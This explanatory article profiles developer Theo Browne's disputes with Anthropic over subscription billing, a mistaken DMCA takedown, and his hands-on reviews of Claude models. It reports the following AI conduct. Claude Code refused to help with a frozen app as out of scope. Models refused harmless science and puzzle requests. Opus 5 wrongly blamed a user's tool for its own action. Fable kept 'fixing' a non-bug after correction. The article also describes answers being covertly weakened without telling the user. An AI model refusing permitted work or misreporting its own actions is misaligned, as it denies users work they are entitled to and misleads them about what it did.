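He liked one part of the idea, a small API budget inside a subscription, which would let people try building their own software on Claude. He said no other provider offered one. But subscribers couldn't spend the May credit on direct API calls from their own code. He would have allowed that and slowed down the particular tools that were overusing plans.

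Anthropic's October credits cover direct API calls, but Pro subscribers don't get them, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. People on the $20 plan, who perhaps have the most to learn, still pay for their own experiments.

### What happened on 15 June

Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. 凤凰网科技 reports that the reversal came about two hours after the company posted that the new billing was in force. Anthropic also withdrew the promised credit and said it was rethinking how subscribers should use agents. It gave no date for a revised plan, according to *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now*.

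The cut that Browne calculated therefore never reached T3 Code's users. On 7 October Anthropic confirmed that use of the Agent SDK through a Claude plan still counts against the ordinary limits. The position at the end of 2026 looks like this:

| How someone uses Claude | What covers the cost |
|---|---|
| Typing into Claude Code or the Claude app | The plan's ordinary limits |
| Agent SDK, signed in with a Claude plan | The plan's ordinary limits |
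| Agent SDK, with an API key from a linked account | Monthly API credits where the plan includes them, then API prices |
| A product that buys its own access, such as T3 Chat | The product's maker, at API prices |

Some outside tools fall under a stricter rule. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) records that in July 2026 Pi, a coding agent with its own software around the model, was warning people who signed in with a Claude plan that Anthropic would bill them by the token. Pi is probably treated differently from T3 Code because it replaces Anthropic's Claude Code instead of running it.

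Even T3 Code's access is insecure. Anthropic's legal terms, which direct product developers to API keys, also reserve the right to enforce its sign-in rules "without prior notice". A developer who compares those terms with the October statement to subscribers could reasonably wonder whether an app like T3 Code has permission or is only being tolerated for now. Browne complains about this uncertainty, which the June pause didn't remove.

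### The mistaken takedown

Browne's copyright dispute with Anthropic began after the company accidentally included source maps in a version of Claude Code it published in spring 2026. Source maps are files that let a reader reconstruct a program's original code. Copies spread on GitHub, and Anthropic sent a takedown notice under the DMCA, the US law that lets copyright holders have infringing material removed from websites. The notice affected more than 8,100 repositories, according to Theo's Takes.

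One of the repositories taken down was Browne's copy of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, in which he had changed one word. The public repository doesn't include the program's source, so his copy didn't contain the leaked code. Anthropic soon retracted the notice for everything except one copy of the leak and about 96 repositories derived from it. By those numbers, nearly 99% of the takedowns were mistakes.

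Browne attributed the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic's lawyers and GitHub. He also praised the company for blaming the leak itself on a manual release process rather than on the employee who ran it. But he said that filing a false notice is illegal and that he would support anyone who brought a class action. Such a case would have been weak, because the statute penalises people who knowingly misrepresent that material infringes, and Browne himself thought the error was an accident.

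He wanted Anthropic to publish the source code, as OpenAI and Google had done with their command-line coding agents. He argued that secrecy had already hurt Anthropic more, through leaks and bad publicity, than openness would. He also pointed to T3 Code, which had about 30,000 users at the time. People had made more than 1,100 copies of it to modify, and some of them weren't programmers and had Claude make the changes. He further claimed that Anthropic keeps its code closed because it is ashamed of the quality, but this is a guess.

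The leak strengthens his case, because Anthropic can't keep secret what thousands of people may have downloaded. But publishing the code would do little to resolve his other complaints. Anthropic controls access to Claude from its own servers, so it could publish all of Claude Code and still decide which programs may run on a $200 plan.

### Does Anthropic have to serve its competitors?

The sale would have made OpenAI the owner of Windsurf, and few companies would willingly supply their main competitor. Anthropic also had no obvious duty to let Windsurf keep scarce capacity until the sale closed. The short notice is harder to defend, because it affected Windsurf's users, who had no part in the negotiations.

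The subscription rules raise a different problem, since the customer has already paid. Anthropic can answer that the flat price is a discount meant to bring people to its own apps. When a subscriber uses that discount in T3 Code, Anthropic supplies the compute and Browne's company gains the user. Sellers often restrict a discount to their own shops, and anyone who wants Claude in another product can buy it through the API. Browne replies that subscribers have the same usage limit in every app, so an hour of ordinary work in T3 Code shouldn't cost Anthropic more than an hour in Claude Code.

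Anthropic describes its platform more favorably than Browne does. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, the two leaders of its developer platform say they try to give outside builders the same building blocks as Anthropic's own teams. Jiang says the company doesn't believe it is the only one that can work out what form AI products should take. The two leaders point to standards that Anthropic has shared with the industry, and to a service that lets customers run agents on other companies' infrastructure.

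That account is compatible with all of Browne's complaints because it concerns tools, not prices. An outside developer can get the same building blocks as the Claude Code team, but can't offer customers Claude at a flat $200 a month without absorbing the cost of heavy users. Anthropic also prefers to stay closed in one area, according to the interview. Its platform leaders think the software around a model should suit one family of models, and they don't want to build a system for switching between different companies' models, which is the purpose of both T3 Chat and T3 Code.

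## Why does he keep praising and using Claude?

Browne returns to Claude whenever Anthropic releases a model that he thinks writes better code than its rivals. In April and May 2026 he preferred OpenAI's models, and he cancelled his Claude subscription twice in May. In June he called Claude Fable 5 the best coding model ever released, and in July he made Claude Opus 5 his default.

### His verdicts before Fable 5

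In 2025 he praised Claude 4 for its web design. Helicone's *Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Technical Review* quotes him comparing the look of web pages made by different models. He gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a pass and GPT-4.1 five out of ten, and said "Claude came out really solid". A model can do well on that test and still be unreliable in a large codebase.

By April 2026 he was unhappy with Claude as an agent. When the Dropbox app froze on his computer, he asked Claude Code for help, and it replied that the problem was outside its area of software engineering. OpenAI's Codex stopped the frozen process, searched the web, and found and removed a duplicate installation, according to Theo's Takes. In his 6 April video he said he was changing "cc", his shortcut for opening Claude Code, to open Codex instead. His reasons included better models, open source code and clearer terms of use.

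He liked Opus 4.7, released later that spring, for following instructions literally. He asked it to modernize the four-year-old code of Ping, his video service, and admired the short upgrade plan it wrote. It then picked an outdated version of Next.js, the framework the app runs on, although he had asked for the latest versions. After an hour of work the app was broken, and another half-hour didn't fix it. Separately, a safety filter stopped the model partway through a harmless code-breaking puzzle.

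"I think the regressions aren't the model," he said, according to *Opus 4.7 Excels at Coding but Safety Kills It*, a machine-written summary with quotations. He blamed Claude Code, and compared the model to a talented carpenter whose employer keeps swapping good tools for plastic ones. Claude Code doesn't fully explain the Next.js mistake, because the model's training data was probably out of date, though better software around the model might have made it search the web.

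On 29 May he reviewed Opus 4.8 after a day's work with it and about $1,000 of tokens. He found its questions better than 4.7's and its TypeScript more natural than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it also made up command-line options for Claude Code that don't exist, and made five bad edits in a row to one file. A new mode could split big jobs among hundreds of agents, and one prompt on the $100 plan used up the five-hour limit in under 30 minutes. According to YouTube Summaries' *Opus 4.8 review* (2026), he thought Codex often did such jobs faster and just as well in a single thread, and he stayed with GPT-5.5.

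### A day with Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but with extra safety filters. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations. Browne published his review of Fable 5 two days after its release, having used it for about 24 hours and run up $2,000 to $3,000 in usage. Even $2,000 would cover ten months of the $200 plan, though he probably paid less in cash because he did some of the work on subscriptions.

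His team used the day to build a text adventure, a Minecraft clone, a multiplayer racing game and a version of T3 Code that runs in a terminal. He also went back to the old Ping app. Fable changed about 15,000 lines, and the app worked after he sent about four rounds of error screenshots, according to YouTube Summaries' *Living with Fable 5* (2026). A bigger rewrite, with a new framework, database and login system, came close to working but broke core features. In another test, Fable got confused while comparing the test and live versions of a system, and it kept trying to fix something that wasn't a bug after he had corrected it.

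The Ping upgrade is better evidence than the games because a new game has no old code to break. Opus 4.7 had failed at nearly the same job a couple of months earlier.

Browne didn't take the published benchmarks at face value:

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Other models | His opinion of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | GPT-5.5: 58.6% | Distrusted it, because models mostly recreate code changes that were in their training data |
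| FrontierCode, Diamond tier | 30% | Opus 4.8: 13%; GPT-5.5: 5.7% | Suspicious, because scores rose and fell erratically as the model reasoned for longer |
| DeepSWE | Close to GPT-5.5 | Opus: lower, at greater cost | Trusted it |
| Skatebench | 79% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% | His own private test |

Fable had large leads on the two tests Browne doubted, roughly tied with GPT-5.5 on the one he trusted, and lost to Google's model on his own test. So his claim that Fable was the best coding model "by a wide margin" must rest mostly on a day of using it. A day is short, but he was working on code he knew well and could tell when the result was wrong.

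Cost was Browne's main complaint. One automated run used up the five-hour limits of two $200 accounts. When he paid by usage instead, he spent $100 in about eight minutes. A full five-hour session used about 25% of his weekly allowance. He expected Anthropic to add a more expensive subsidized plan, and by October it had one at $500.

He still told viewers to use Fable while their subscriptions covered it. He thought they would do better to spend $200 on ten proposed changes and keep three than to spend $1,000 on one they couldn't use. Anthropic had promised subscribers Fable at no extra cost only until 22 June, and it suspended the model within days of the launch and later restored it.

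### Weaker answers without notice

Browne also objected that Fable could give some customers deliberately weaker answers at full price without telling them. Anthropic's documents confirm that it launched the model this way.

Anthropic's launch post listed three kinds of request that Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. It disclosed a fourth restriction, on work to build the most advanced language models, in the system card, a 319-page safety document. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken it by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The card described this as "not visible to the user", as quoted by Goldman (2026)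 in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It targeted jobs such as designing AI chips and large-scale training systems, so it probably didn't affect Browne's web apps and games. But he couldn't have checked, because a programmer who got a poor answer had no way to know whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had restricted it.

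On 10 June, before Browne's video came out, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that it had hidden the restriction because people can probe a visible filter, so a visible one has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new design on 11 June. Flagged requests in the Claude apps now go to an Opus model with a notice, and the API by default blocks them and returns a reason. Browne was right about the version he had been testing, but his complaint was out of date almost immediately.

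Anthropic warned that customers might see more false alarms because of the change. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Browne's point about the visible filters was weaker. He noted that Artificial Analysis saw 8% of its requests go to Opus, while Anthropic had said less than 5%. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic was counting sessions rather than requests, and benchmark questions probably involve more biology and security than ordinary work does.

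### Opus 5 becomes his default

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026). Browne had been switching between Fable, which wrote cleaner code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was better at doing what he asked. He had been adding features to T3 Code to make the switching easier. After a day of coding with Opus 5, he chose it for when he didn't want to think about which model to use, because it wrote clean enough code and followed his requests well enough.

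In one test he had Opus 5 and Fable 5 each write a plan and then review the other's. Each preferred the other's plan. He then had Sol score both plans blind, and it gave Opus's 8.3 and Fable's 6.0. This was a single task judged by another AI model, so it is weaker evidence than his day of coding.

He also warned viewers that Opus 5 wouldn't halve their costs, even though its price per token was half Fable's. On Artificial Analysis's tests, Opus 5 used about 37,000 tokens per task, compared with Fable's 33,000, and cost about $2.03 per task, roughly a quarter less than Fable's $2.75.

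His own usage fell by much more. According to *Opus 5 Is My New Default Model*, a day's work on Opus 5 took about 12% of his weekly limit, while a day on Fable had taken about one and a half weekly limits. Fable use was capped at half the weekly limit, which explains part of the difference. If he was counting against that cap, a day on Fable used about six times as much as a day on Opus. He had probably also been giving Fable bigger jobs, since the cost per task doesn't differ by nearly that much.

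Opus 5 had faults too. It repeatedly opened a browser he hadn't asked for, then wrongly attributed this to a tool he had written before correcting itself. He still thought Fable wrote the best code to read and had more knowledge of obscure bugs, but he found it less thorough. He planned to use Opus 5 for code he meant to keep and have Fable and Sol review it.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 addressed several common complaints about Fable, including its price, its refusals of harmless science questions and Anthropic's policy of keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days. Browne had said the 30-day policy blocked many legal and business uses. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so his July ranking may not describe what he uses now.

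### Is he inconsistent?

The main evidence against him is what he did in May and June. On 14 May, after Anthropic announced its separate credit for programmatic use, he cancelled his plan and said he would move to Codex. He also offered to donate $10 to open-source software for each screenshot of a cancelled Claude subscription. *Theo Cancels, Bun Defects to Rust & 'Programming Languages Aren't Lock-In Anymore'* (2026), written the next day, guessed that the pledge had already reached its cap. People replying to him discussed moving to Codex or other tools or, if they were more cautious, paying for both.

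He soon resubscribed. In the 29 May video, he said that he had cancelled again, that the plan would end on 28 June, and that he hoped Anthropic would release a Mythos model before then. A monthly plan ending then probably started on 28 May, two weeks after his first cancellation. By 11 June he was using two $200 accounts, though Anthropic didn't pause the new rule until 15 June.

He had practical reasons to return. He makes videos about new models, and he can't test a plan's limits without subscribing to it. Buying one month and cancelling immediately also commits him to very little. But many of the people he had urged to leave presumably needed Claude for their work too. Anyone who cancelled because of his pledge could fairly ask why he was running two accounts four weeks later.

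The boycott was also unlikely to worry Anthropic much. StationLM's *The AI Daily Brief* cites spending data from the company Ramp that put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business adoption for the first time, at 34.4% to 32.2%. Paul Wakim, replying to Browne, asked why a company pursuing giant contracts would care about tech enthusiasts.

The charge of inconsistency is much weaker against his opinions. He can think both that Fable writes excellent code and that Anthropic was wrong to secretly weaken some answers. Many of his complaints depend on Claude being good. If programmers thought Codex was as good for every job, a rule against using a Claude plan in T3 Code would be a minor nuisance, because they could switch and keep the same interface. Browne seems to have understood this when he cancelled. YouTube Summaries reports that he planned to keep Claude in T3 Code and let users run Anthropic's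 own interface inside it if they wanted their full limits.

His anger doesn't seem to determine his reviews either. He praised Fable less than a month after asking people to cancel, when a bad review would have suited his campaign. The evidence from April is less clear, because he called OpenAI's models better in the same video where he attacked Anthropic's treatment of OpenClaw.
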